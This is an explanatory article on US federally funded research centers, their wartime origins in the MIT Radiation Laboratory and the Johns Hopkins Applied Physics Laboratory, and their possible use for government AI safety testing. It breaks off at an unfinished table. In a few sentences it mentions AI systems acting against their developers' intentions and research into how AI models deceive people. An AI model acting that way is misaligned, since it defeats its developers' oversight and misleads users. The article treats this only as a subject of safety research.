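# Federally funded research centers descended from wartime laboratories as models for government AI safety work

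## What federally funded research centers are

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a laboratory or institute that a US government agency funds over many years and an outside organization, usually a university or a non-profit company, runs under contract. The 41 FFRDCs work on subjects as varied as nuclear weapons, air traffic, cancer and astronomy. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly and paid universities to organize them. For research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, government agencies could hire researchers themselves, give grants to universities or buy the work from companies. Some recent proposals would instead give part of the work to FFRDCs.

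AI safety work is research and testing meant to find, measure and reduce serious harm from AI systems. People could cause such harm by misusing a model, for instance to break into a hospital's computers, or the systems could cause it themselves by acting against their developers' intentions. The systems that cause most concern are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Private companies build and hold these models and supply most of the evidence about their safety. The US and British governments have also tested some of them, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests the companies ran or on assessors they picked. But the American arrangements are voluntary, so the government sees what developers agree to show it.

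### The working parts of a center

Every FFRDC has a sponsor, the federal agency that funds the center, sets its purpose and reviews it. An operating contractor employs the staff and runs the center from day to day. At Lincoln Laboratory, a defense electronics laboratory near Boston, the sponsor is the Department of Defense and the operator is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so a radar engineer there works for MIT. Industrial firms can also be operators. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories, the largest center. An operator with other business has to keep the center as a separate unit.

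The two sides sign a written sponsoring agreement. The *FAR Overhaul*, a revised text of the federal purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), currently requires the agreement to define the center's mission, settle who owns the assets if the relationship ends, and state whether the center may work for anyone besides its sponsor. The agreement lasts at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it, after a review, for up to five years at a time.

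In practice the limit works more as a schedule for reviews than as an end date. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (Gallo, 2026). The regulation encourages such long relationships, on the reasoning that good scientists will join an organization they expect to last, and that staff who stay for years learn the sponsor's problems well enough to respond quickly.

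A center also gets to see things that an ordinary contractor does not. Its special access covers government data, facilities and employees, and it extends to data from the government's suppliers, including trade secrets. A company bidding to build a missile would hardly let a rival study its drawings. It can more easily accept a reader that will never build missiles, and most of the restrictions on FFRDCs follow from this bargain:

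- A center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning any stake, such as making the product under review, that could bias its advice.
- It must disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.
- It may not use its access to compete with private companies, and it may not bid against them for federal contracts, except for the contract to run an FFRDC.
- It may not manufacture in quantity unless a law allows it.

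The ban on competing does not cover the operator's other business, so MIT's campus departments can seek federal research money even though Lincoln Laboratory is restricted. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026), which put the revised rules into effect for defense contracts on 1 February 2026, also lets Lincoln itself and two other research laboratories answer solicitations for programs that promote research or technology transfer.

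The access clause does not require anyone to hand over an unreleased AI model, and a developer that sells nothing to the government is not a supplier. To get access to such a model, a center would still need the developer's agreement or a separate law.

The government agency that sponsors a center decides what it works on, but the regulation also requires the center to act "with objectivity and independence". In practice, this independence is technical. The center chooses its methods, reaches its own findings and can tell the sponsor unwelcome things. This creates a strain, because the agency that receives the bad news also renews the agreement.

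Independence from industry is easier to show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends FFRDCs as assessors of frontier AI partly because their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money and have nothing to gain from a particular verdict. Businesses paid for only about $257 million of the research at all the centers in fiscal 2025, less than 1 percent of the total, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). But the argument covers only pressure from industry, and a center with a single dominant customer still has good reason to care what that customer thinks.

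### How other arrangements differ

The most direct alternative to an FFRDC is a laboratory staffed by civil servants. The Department of Energy has one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, alongside sixteen national laboratories that are FFRDCs. A government-staffed laboratory gives the agency full control but must follow federal rules on pay and hiring. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* explains that the department keeps its FFRDCs outside government so that managers can attract and keep scientists and engineers. FFRDCs have more freedom over pay and hiring, but it is still limited because the sponsor pays the salaries and has to keep costs reasonable.

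The United States already has a government-staffed unit for AI testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A contractor's employees would be only slightly further removed from such a request, because the sponsor could pass it on.

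University grants give researchers much more discretion. Under federal rules, agencies may use contracts only when the main purpose is to get something for the government's own direct benefit or use. They should use grants or cooperative agreements to support research for some other public purpose. A professor with a grant to study how AI models deceive people must make an honest attempt at that study, but the agency cannot redirect her to test a new model within days.

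Under an ordinary research contract, an agency defines the work it needs, invites proposals and picks the organization with the best ideas and expertise. The contractor has no right to special access, and it is usually free to sell to the companies whose products it may later have to judge. Congress has exempted FFRDCs from the normal requirement to compete for work, but under the regulation a sponsor may create one only for a special long-term need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. Anyone who wants an FFRDC for AI safety would have to show that universities, testing firms and government units could not do the job as well.

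The closest relative of the FFRDC is the university affiliated research center (UARC), which the Defense Department uses to maintain an essential research or engineering capability inside a university. The department's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) defines a UARC as part of a university or college that has a long-term relationship with the department and receives an average of more than $6 million a year from contracts awarded without competition. Centers that existed before fiscal 2010 kept the older threshold of $2 million. Like an FFRDC, a UARC has broad access to information and must avoid conflicts of interest.

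The main differences are that a UARC must belong to a university, must have education as part of its mission and may compete for more outside work. It can bid for science and technology projects unless its contract forbids this, but it generally may not bid against industry for development or production work that draws on expertise it built with its noncompetitive funding. Gallo counts 15 UARCs, all with defense sponsors. Federal commitments to individual centers in fiscal 2023 ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

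### Size and types today

Twelve federal agencies sponsored or co-sponsored the 41 FFRDCs as of February 2026. The government paid for over $31 billion of research and development at the centers in fiscal 2024, which was 17 percent of all federally financed research and development, up from 5 percent in 1953. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that total spending, including the small non-federal part, reached $31.8 billion in fiscal 2025, but the increase over the previous year was the smallest since 2014 and did not keep up with inflation.

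Twelve centers each spend more than $1 billion a year and together account for four fifths of total FFRDC spending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's center for nuclear waste analysis, by contrast, spent $4.4 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, already sponsors a small FFRDC for cybersecurity, which spent $23.6 million that year. An FFRDC can therefore be large or small, and at least one agency directly involved in AI testing has experience sponsoring one.

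The official classification sorts the centers by what they do:

- Research and development laboratories, of which there are 26, develop and prototype new technology. Lincoln Laboratory is one, with $1.36 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024.
- Study and analysis centers, 10 in all, advise agencies on policy and strategy. Project Air Force, which the RAND Corporation runs for the Air Force, is an example and spent $47.8 million.
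- Systems engineering and integration centers number 5. Systems engineering means specifying, connecting and testing the parts of a large technical system so that the whole works. The National Security Engineering Center, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs for the Defense Department, spent $1.43 billion.

AI safety work spans all three types of center. Inventing a way to detect deception in a model is laboratory research. Advising an agency on where to set a danger threshold is closer to study and analysis, and checking whether a developer's safeguards work together resembles systems engineering. The type of center affects the cost, since a study center mainly needs analysts while a laboratory needs equipment, which in AI means a great deal of computing power.

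### The Radiation Laboratory and its descendants

The best-known wartime ancestor is the Radiation Laboratory, which MIT opened in October 1940 under a government contract. Its name concealed its task, which was to build radar around the cavity magnetron. A British mission had just brought over this device, which generated microwaves (short radio waves) at far higher power than any American source. The laboratory's staff created more than 100 radar systems and designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war, according to MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* (1996). Their work included bombing radars for aircraft, search radars for ships, sets for aiming guns, and LORAN, a long-range navigation system. Industry built about $1.5 billion worth of radar to the laboratory's designs, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The staff grew from some 30 physicists to a peak of nearly 4,000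 people. The American Institute of Physics gives a figure of almost 3,900 for late 1945, while Lincoln Laboratory's history gives 3,500. The Radiation Laboratory closed on 31 December 1945.

Several organizations came out of it or out of the same system of wartime contracts. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) issued most of those contracts and paid for most wartime science apart from the later stages of the atomic bomb's development.

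| Organization | Founded | Parent | Legal form today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | 1940 | MIT, under a federal wartime contract | Closed in 1945 |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | 1942 | Johns Hopkins University, under an OSRD contract | UARC with the Navy as sponsor |
| Research Laboratory of Electronics | 1946 | The Radiation Laboratory's Basic Research Division | MIT campus laboratory, neither FFRDC nor UARC |
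| Lincoln Laboratory | 1951 | MIT, with staff and methods from the Radiation Laboratory | FFRDC with the Defense Department as sponsor |
| MITRE | 1958 | Lincoln Laboratory | Non-profit company that operates six FFRDCs |

The line of descent is looser than it looks in a table. Only the Research Laboratory of Electronics directly took over a working part of the Radiation Laboratory. Lincoln Laboratory came more than five years after the Radiation Laboratory closed and inherited people and a way of running projects. Sources disagree about when Lincoln began. Gallo mistakenly places it in the Second World War, MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 1952 in its history of the Radiation Laboratory, and the Department of Defense lists 1951. The Applied Physics Laboratory is a sibling of the Radiation Laboratory, not a descendant. MITRE is a company, not an FFRDC, which is easy to miss because the National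 Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) has its name beside centers for defense, aviation, health care, tax administration, homeland security and cybersecurity.

Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and other Energy Department laboratories also grew out of a wartime project, the one to build the atomic bomb. The government relied on contractors there too. The University of California ran Los Alamos until 2006, and Triad National Security, a partnership that includes the university, runs it now. The Energy Department supplied 58 percent of federal research money at FFRDCs in fiscal 2025 and the Defense Department 23 percent, so figures for the whole system describe the nuclear and energy laboratories better than they describe the laboratories descended from wartime radar research.

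## 1940–1945: wartime research contracts with universities

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Foundations and industry financed most academic science, and many professors preferred this because they feared that public money would restrict their freedom. In June 1940, during the German invasion of France, Vannevar Bush proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on weapons. Bush was an electrical engineer who had left the vice-presidency of MIT to run the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on 27 June and made Bush its chairman.

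The eight members included Karl Compton, the president of MIT, James Conant, the president of Harvard, Frank Jewett of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and one officer each from the Army and Navy. At their first meeting, on 2 July, they decided to contract research out instead of doing it themselves. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this a radical move for its time. A Harvard Gazette interview with Gross, *U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world. Here's how it got started* (2025), goes further and credits the war with the invention of the federal research contract. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which Bush also chaired, had already made a few contracts with universities for studies and reports, so "invention" is a little strong, but the scale and most of the terms of the wartime contracts were new.

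### Why Bush chose contracts

The Army and Navy had their own laboratories, and Bush could have asked for more of them. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968; first published in 1946), by the official historian of the wartime research effort, gives two reasons why that looked unpromising. Service laboratories always risked being overwhelmed by routine testing once war began, and they had attracted few outstanding scientists in peacetime because industry and universities offered better pay and more freedom. Bush gave a further objection to a congressional committee in January 1945. He said the services placed research under the officers who bought weapons, and judged those officers by how many standard weapons they delivered. The officers therefore had reason to resist new devices, which upset their schedules.

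Commissioning scientists as officers would have put them into a chain of command, which Baxter thought suited military operations but was bad for scientific inquiry. It would also have emptied the universities, as had happened to some extent in the First World War. Germany drafted thousands of scientists and waited until 1943 to release several thousand of them to laboratories, which Baxter judged too late to matter much. Industry had good laboratories, but the committee expected the services to overload it with production orders and did not want to rely on it too heavily at first.

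Bush also favored contracts for political reasons, because he distrusted large government bureaucracies. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens, 1994) traces the contract strategy to an older, conservative habit of meeting public needs through private organizations.

The original plan was to leave scientists on their own campuses, which pleased both them and their university presidents. The chemists on the committee tried hard to keep to this plan, but after some months they found that they could not visit scattered researchers often enough to keep them informed of one another's progress, so they set up central laboratories at several universities. Radar and rocket research needed central laboratories from the start because both required ready access to airfields. The policy of using existing institutions therefore led to some very large new laboratories,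 with universities providing the premises and employing the staff.

In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the NDRC inside a larger agency, the OSRD, which Bush also led. The OSRD could receive regular appropriations from Congress, and it also covered engineering development and military medicine. It spent over $536 million on research and development by mid-1946.

### From proposal to contract

A project could begin with an idea from the Army, the Navy, an Allied government or the NDRC's own scientists. A section, a small group of specialists, worked the idea into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The NDRC voted on proposals at weekly meetings, and Bush made the final decision. Urgent requests could go straight to him. In medical research, laboratories instead sent in their own proposals and committees of outside experts graded them, which was an early use of peer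 review on a large scale.

The NDRC section for radar was the Microwave Committee, which already existed when the British mission arrived with the magnetron in the autumn of 1940. The NDRC placed the new Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which had a handful of scientists with microwave experience and could attract more. MIT was also close to the ocean and to Boston's airport, where the staff could test equipment. Compton supervised the NDRC division that included the section, so what became the NDRC's largest program went to the university where he was president.

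The NDRC searched for contractors systematically. Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities about their staff and facilities, and Conant followed up with fifty that had extensive research facilities. The resulting list, which the staff nicknamed "the Bible", helped them find institutions that could start work with the fewest new people and buildings. The NDRC put speed and quality ahead of cost and did not try to spread the money evenly.

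Once the NDRC had approved a project, it sent the contractor a letter of intent, which promised that a contract would follow. Contractors almost always started work on the basis of this letter. Research at the Radiation Laboratory began on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and the government settled the contract. Contracts were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that the NDRC would extend them if the work went well.

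The most important clause described the task in deliberately loose terms. The contractor agreed to carry out studies and experiments on a given problem and to deliver a final report by a set date. Irvin Stewart, the NDRC's executive secretary, who devised its system for processing contracts, says of the clause that "no attempt was made to dictate the method of handling the problem" (quoted in Gross and Sampat). His *Organizing scientific research for war* (1948) is the main first-hand account of these arrangements.

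Bush explained the reasoning behind the contracts to Senator Harley Kilgore in a December 1945 letter, which Owens reproduces. Neither side knew what the research would find or cost, so the government could not write specifications, ask for competitive bids or demand a bond against failure. It paid the contractor for time and skill whether or not the problem was solved. The arrangement was something between a purchase and a grant, because the government chose the problem, as a buyer would, but left the method to the scientists.

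### Costs and overhead

Many universities had no experience of charging a government for research, and the OSRD had to invent the rules. Its principle was "no-profit, no-loss", according to *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025), meaning that the contractor should recover the full cost of the work and nothing more. Direct costs such as salaries, equipment and supplies were easy to reimburse, since the contractor submitted vouchers for them. Overhead was harder because it covers things like buildings, shared equipment and administrators, which serve many projects at once.

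In 1942 Bush set flat rates for indirect costs. A university could claim 50 percent on top of the salaries it paid for OSRD work, while firms could claim 100 percent, on the grounds that they paid taxes and universities did not. Jewett called the policy "more or less arbitrary but seemingly equitable". There were no accepted accounting standards for separating direct from indirect costs, and James Killian, later president of MIT, described the search for the correct rate as metaphysical.

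The flat rates were often too generous. A small staff audited the largest contractors, and after the war 51 percent of them had to refund money. MIT kept the 50 percent rate on its smaller contracts but negotiated ceilings on overhead for all of them. At the end of the war, the two sides fixed the final sum in a separate contract for overhead alone. Stewart concluded that institutions neither gained nor lost money. This may be true of the final accounts, but only because auditors recovered the excess.

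The contractor also carried some risk. When Congress was late with its appropriations in July 1941, MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee up to $500,000 in salaries for the Radiation Laboratory's key staff. Compton feared this would not be enough and obtained a personal guarantee for another $500,000 from John D. Rockefeller Jr. Federal money arrived soon afterwards.

By the spring of 1943 the government had spent $28 million on radar research, roughly 15 percent of the $188 million budgeted for the OSRD and its predecessor over the three years to June 1943. It had spent $19 million on nuclear fission before transferring that work to the Army. MIT received most of the radar division's money. At its peak, MIT's radar laboratory had more than twice as many people as the OSRD, which never had more than about 1,500.

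### Who owned the inventions

The NDRC's first patent clause gave the committee sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign. They had built up their knowledge over years at their own expense. Under this clause, the government could in principle license a company's invention to its competitors while refusing a license to the company that made it.

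After long negotiations, the NDRC wrote a second version. It gave the contractor the first option to file for a patent and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free license for military and national defense purposes. The NDRC wanted the license to cover every government use, but the companies would not agree. If a contractor declined to file, the government could do so, and the contractor then received a free license. This version became known as the "long form" and the original as the "short form".

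The short form stayed in use where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. This was the case at the Radiation Laboratory, so the government, not MIT, had the first claim on radar inventions made there. Early contracts for fission research used the long form, but the OSRD converted them to the short form once an atomic bomb looked possible. The choice of clause depended on bargaining power as well as principle, since firms had products and markets to protect, while the radar laboratory would not have existed without federal money.

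### Reporting and closing down

Besides submitting the final report, a contractor had to disclose all its inventions before the government would settle the account. Because the contracts were short, the OSRD could end a disappointing project by declining to extend it. Ending a successful one was more awkward. In June 1945 Lee DuBridge, the Radiation Laboratory's director, wrote a memorandum on its future program. One argument for an extension was that closure would suddenly release five hundred men under thirty, who would lose their draft exemption and resume their scientific training late.

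The laboratory closed at the end of that year anyway. The OSRD still had 260 contracts open in November 1947 because of unfinished patent business, and fourteen staff to handle them.

### Who set the radar priorities

Under the contract, the government chose which problems to work on, but scientists held many of the government positions involved in choosing. From August 1942 the main planning group for radar was a subcommittee serving the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military commanders. Compton chaired it, and DuBridge was a member along with officers from the Army and Navy. The group would assume a future operation, such as a landing in North Africa, and work out what radar the operation would need. Baxter reports that DuBridge took the consensus of these fortnightly meetings back to the laboratory's steering committee, where it had immediate influence. The Joint Chiefs approved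 the group's reports.

DuBridge's seat gave the laboratory a say in its own instructions. The staff could also change priorities, because many of them worked with officers at bases and at the front and saw how the sets performed. Bush recalled that most of the worthwhile programs started where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. The committee and Bush still had to approve proposals from such meetings, so the scientists' influence depended on persuading people who were mostly scientists themselves.

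The scientists had less say over strategy. The committee above the radar group never made contact with the staff officers who planned campaigns, and Baxter regarded relations between scientists and the military at that level as an unsolved problem. At lower levels, the services kept moving their liaison officers to other posts, so scientists often had to start again with someone new.

At one point someone proposed splitting the microwave work among several universities because the laboratory had grown too large. The NDRC refused, judging that a split would reduce efficiency and make security and coordination harder. Gross and Sampat see a general rule that it makes sense to concentrate work that is hard to divide, such as radar, which was a systems engineering problem. The OSRD spread malaria drug testing widely, since researchers could do it in many places at once.

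### Evidence on the effects

The OSRD's contractors produced radar sets, rockets and the proximity fuze, a radio device that set off a shell near its target. The contribution of the contract itself is much harder to judge. Baxter compares the American system with Germany's and Japan's. Japan is the more useful comparison because its Army and Navy gave small grants to individual scientists instead of placing contracts with universities. Baxter rated Japan's use of its academic scientists as only 10 percent effective by Allied standards, but Japan also had weaker industrial laboratories and an Army and Navy that barely cooperated. Baxter was also writing the OSRD's own history, and Gross and Sampat warn that accounts by participants may reflect their views on postwar policy.

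There is better evidence on the long-run effects on American industry. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all the OSRD's contracts, more than 2,200 by their count, and linked them to US patents. They studied clusters, each defined as one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the center of wartime radar research. They measured the share of each cluster's patents in the 1940s that came from OSRD work, then compared high-share with low-share clusters from 1930 to 1970.

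Clusters with the heaviest OSRD involvement and clusters with none followed similar patenting trends before the war, but by 1970 the first group was producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year. Clusters with twice the OSRD share had 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. In Middlesex, an extreme case, electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly, and in 1960 stood at ten times the prewar level.

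Gross and Sampat found that much of the growth came from firms that moved in or started up nearby. Continued work by the same wartime firms and inventors did not account for it. Later federal spending, including the Pentagon's, helped, but the growth did not depend on it. Counties and industries with more OSRD research also gained more new firms and jobs.

The similar prewar trends make it less likely that the OSRD had merely picked places that were about to grow. Later events could still have favored the same technologies, and patents are a poor measure of a weapon's military value. The study compares places with more and less OSRD research. Its larger limitation for designing a laboratory is that it does not compare research done under contract with research in equally funded government laboratories, so it supports large, directed research programs more strongly than it supports running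 them through universities.

In their 2022 paper, Gross and Sampat are cautious about copying the model. Bush had direct access to the president, an effectively unlimited budget and scientists whose friends and relatives were at war. The OSRD could also draw on basic science from before the war, and its users were the armed services, which made it easier to agree on what was needed. Some of the OSRD's successes did not depend on the standard contract. Drug companies paid for their own work on producing natural penicillin, and many firms in the malaria program never signed a formal contract, perhaps because of the patent terms.

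### Kilgore, Owens and the replies

Kilgore, a Democrat from West Virginia, complained during the war that research money went to big business and a handful of universities. Small firms, independent inventors and less prestigious universities had little part in the work, and many contractors could keep their patents. He believed these arrangements slowed wartime research and concentrated its benefits, and he proposed a National Science Foundation that would spread funds more widely after the war.

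He was right about the concentration. Ten states received 90 percent of the NDRC's spending, and ten states received 90 percent of the medical spending. The NDRC's leaders had expected this criticism but thought speed mattered more. Stewart wrote that the need for speed "hung like a sword" over the committee. The Radiation Laboratory was at MIT, but its staff in 1945 came from 69 academic institutions across the country, and only one MIT professor sat on its steering committee. But the institutions that lent their scientists had to find replacements, and some of the scientists who moved to the central laboratories never went back.

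Kilgore's point about patents applies mainly to industry, since the big university laboratories worked under the short form. His claim that concentration slowed the research is harder to support. Radar research, at least, seems to have benefited from having most of its researchers in one place. The 2023 study supports his claim about the distribution of benefits, finding that wartime spending widened the differences in inventive output between regions.

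Owens makes a different criticism, of Bush's management. The OSRD centralized the direction of research in Washington and left the work to private contractors. This allowed Bush to mobilize quickly, but in Owens's view it also encouraged public-private arrangements to multiply without control, and civilian oversight failed as a result. Owens also cites some evidence of friction during the war. In notes from a Navy project, the researcher L. L. Beranek stressed the need to avoid bureaucratic complications. For the project's staff, this included sending reports to the Navy without prior approval from their OSRD superiors.

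Disputes over territory were common. Two NDRC divisions fought over gun-aiming radar, and Bush had to settle at least one such quarrel by decree. But officials at the Bureau of the Budget, who had no stake in the OSRD's reputation, attributed its success in 1944 largely to its independent status. Gross and Sampat regard central coordination as one of the OSRD's strengths, because someone had to connect laboratories, manufacturers and the services. Their account is mostly compatible with that of Owens, whose main criticism concerns what happened after the emergency. Bush wanted a single weapons research program under civilian oversight, and feared what he called an "uncoordinated scramble between services". By the beginning of 1946, about a quarter of the OSRD's end-of-war program had already passed to the military, two thirds of that to the Navy.

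## Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 1942 to today

The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) grew out of the NDRC's Section T, named for its chairman, Merle Tuve, a physicist at Bush's Carnegie Institution. In August 1940 his group began trying to develop a fuze that would explode an anti-aircraft shell when it passed close to an aircraft, which would turn many near misses into kills. Gunners at the time had to score a direct hit or set a timer before firing and hope that it ran out at the right moment.

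### The proximity fuze

Section T investigated fuzes that worked by light, sound or radio, and chose radio for shells. *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), a history in the laboratory's technical digest, explains how the radio fuze worked. Each fuze held a small radio transmitter and receiver. It sent out continuous waves, and an aircraft reflected some of them back. As the shell approached, the reflections grew stronger and combined with the outgoing waves to produce a ripple signal, which vacuum tubes amplified. Within about 70 feet of the target, the ripple was strong enough to trip an electronic switch. A charged capacitor then fired a detonator, which set off the shell.

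All of this had to survive being shot from a gun and be safe for the gun's crew. One safety switch used mercury to short the firing circuit. The shell's spin forced the mercury through a porous wall, which removed the short once the shell was clear of the gun. The safety standard allowed at most one burst at the muzzle in a million rounds.

A complete fuze worked in a test firing by September 1941, and by January 1942 the design was ready for a production contract. APL opened that spring, after the basic invention was made. Its job was to make the fuze reliable, get it into mass production and teach the armed forces to use it.

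The proximity fuze took more than 40 industrial and academic contractors, according to Carnegie Science's *Developing Proximity Fuze*. Tuve deliberately duplicated some of the work. Section T started five companies on tubes rugged enough to be fired from a gun. All five designs survived firing, but some were harder to manufacture than others. One company never got beyond laboratory quantities. Another peaked at 4,000 tubes a day and a third at 20,000, while the main supplier was making 260,000 a day by September 1944. The fifth made two million tubes of such poor quality that production stopped. Tuve attributed the differences to design features that limited production in ways nobody could predict.

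The laboratory's scientists also involved themselves in factory procedure. Richard Roberts, the physicist in charge of the radio fuze, recalled that the manufacturer Crosley wanted two weeks, new blueprints and seven approvals to change a component, but that the assembly line needed only "a different basket of components" (quoted in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993).

The Navy provided ships, proving grounds and drones for testing. In April 1942 the testers hung a full-scale aircraft target from a balloon and fired at it. In August the cruiser USS Cleveland tried production fuzes against drones in Chesapeake Bay and destroyed all three on the first day with four bursts. Once deliveries began that autumn, the Navy flew a tenth of each day's output back to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, to check quality.

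Three APL scientists took naval commissions and traveled with the first 5,000 shells to the Pacific, where they helped train the crews. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser USS Helena shot down a Japanese aircraft with the new fuze. Tuve wanted the laboratory to follow its product to the battlefield, but military commanders decided where the fuze could be used. At first they barred its use over land, where an enemy might recover a dud and copy it. By the end of the war, industry had produced 22 million fuzes.

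### From wartime contractor to Navy laboratory

By early 1942 the fuze project had outgrown its rooms at the Carnegie Institution. Bush asked Johns Hopkins University to set up a laboratory responsible for the fuze, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy and Applied Physics Laboratory* (1964). The university signed a contract with the OSRD on 10 March and leased a garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, where work began around 1 May. It agreed to supply space, equipment, a test site and staff. D. Luke Hopkins, a trustee, represented the university in all matters concerning APL and described its purpose as seeing that the job went smoothly and efficiently.

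Tuve kept technical control. He had led the government's section and now also directed the contractor's laboratory, so he both helped define the problem and ran the work on it. The staff grew from 100 in 1942 to 700 in 1944. According to the laboratory's own history, it is doubtful that this could have happened without the university as operator. That is plausible, but the laboratory is an interested party.

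In the mid-1940s the Navy took over the laboratory's funding from the OSRD. At the end of the war it asked Johns Hopkins to keep the laboratory going, and the university agreed. Muller, in the laboratory's technical digest, traces the lasting relationship to a 1945 request that made defense of the fleet APL's principal mission. By the early 1950s APL was working mainly on guided missiles under a contract with the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, according to Physics Today's *The Applied Physics Laboratory Research Center*. It had also added a center for basic research, hoping that fundamental and applied work would benefit each other.

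When APL moved from fuzes to missiles, it was still protecting ships from air attack, and the Navy was still its main customer. It needed new expertise, but it did not have to find a new sponsor or persuade the Navy that the problem still mattered. The Radiation Laboratory had also been successful and still had work it could have done, but it closed. APL survived because the Navy wanted it to continue and Johns Hopkins was willing to run it.

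The historian Michael Aaron Dennis examined APL alongside MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory in *Our First Line of Defense* (1994), a study of university laboratories and the postwar state. Part of what Johns Hopkins gained from APL was a fee, which the Navy paid on top of the laboratory's costs, at first as a fixed sum for administration. In a 1962 letter to the Navy, the university's president, Milton Eisenhower, wrote that the fee's main purpose was to provide a reserve to keep the staff together if the relationship with the government changed substantially. The two sides agreed that the reserve should cover four months of operating costs.

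By 1993 the reserve held only about half the $72 million this required. That year $9.1 million of the fee also went to the rest of the university for teaching, research and related administration, up from $2.3 million ten years earlier. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Navy Proposed Follow-on Research and Development Contract for Johns Hopkins University* (1994), which reports these figures, found that nobody had fully reassessed the fee since Eisenhower's letter.

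In return, the university accepted a large division that did much of its work in secret and whose main purpose came from the Navy. The Navy is still involved in daily administration. Slides from the Navy UARC Office (2022) list the office's duties, including certifying security clearances for the centers' overhead staff and overseeing the centers' security procedures.

### On and off the federal list

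In the 1960s APL joined the government's list of federal contract research centers, the earlier name for FFRDCs. In 1973 the Navy asked Congress to remove APL from the list. It argued that APL was viable without special treatment and could compete, and that since APL received no preference, it should not face the scrutiny and limits that came with the label.

The Pentagon's research director supported the change in February 1976. He relied on a study in which the Defense Science Board, an advisory committee, said that the Navy gave APL tasks only after fully considering other suppliers. Congress approved, and APL left the list in fiscal 1978, according to the *Annotated List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*, a National Science Foundation record.

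Soon after Congress agreed, the Navy declared that APL had essential capabilities that the Navy needed to preserve, and on that ground it kept awarding the laboratory contracts without competition. It did this although it had earlier argued that APL could compete, in order to free the laboratory from the rules for contract centers. The new position had a legal basis in the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which allows an agency to skip full competition to maintain an essential research or engineering capability at an educational or non-profit institution. But APL now had much of the security of an FFRDC without the restrictions.

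The Department of Defense Inspector General challenged the arrangement in 1994, when the Navy was preparing a new contract worth up to $1.2 billion over three years. The Navy listed nine essential capabilities, which the auditors thought broad enough to cover virtually every technology relevant to missiles, space systems, shipboard combat and submarine detection. It had added up what its offices expected to spend at APL, rather than working out how much money it needed to preserve those capabilities. Navy contracting officials told the auditors that they had always contracted for the laboratory's entire staff.

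The auditors looked at 55 of the 286 task orders for fiscal 1993 and judged only two suitable for award without competition. Those two accounted for $1.8 million of the $162.9 million total. APL also passed a third of its contract spending to subcontractors, which suggested that other organizations could do some of the work. The Navy disagreed and said all 55 tasks fell within the contract's purpose. The sample was not statistical, and the judgment about which tasks needed APL was partly subjective, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The auditors accepted that the laboratory's staff were excellent and did not want the Navy to stop using it.

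The second audit is harder to dismiss because it checked what officials had done. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Navy Research and Development Contract for Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory* (1995) found that for 31 of 36 task orders, defense officials had not tried to find out whether anyone else could do the work. The officials said that the Navy contract was convenient or that they were following existing practice. NASA had placed the other five orders, and its contracting staff had confirmed for each that APL was the best qualified source.

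The Navy was already tightening its procedures. In April 1995 it identified six core capabilities for the laboratory and planned to cut the contract's list of nine essential capabilities to match. It asked nine customers outside the Navy, with about $100 million of work a year, to make their own contracts. It also intended to open about $80 million of its own tasks to competition over two years.

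The Pentagon created the university affiliated research center (UARC) category in 1996, partly to formalize university relationships that dated back to the war, such as the Navy's with APL. APL has been a UARC since then. The 2010 management plan addressed one of the auditors' main complaints by requiring any office that sends work to a UARC to explain why the center is the right choice for that task.

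### How UARC and FFRDC rules differ

The table compares the two forms as the Defense Department uses them.

| | UARC | FFRDC |
|---|---|---|
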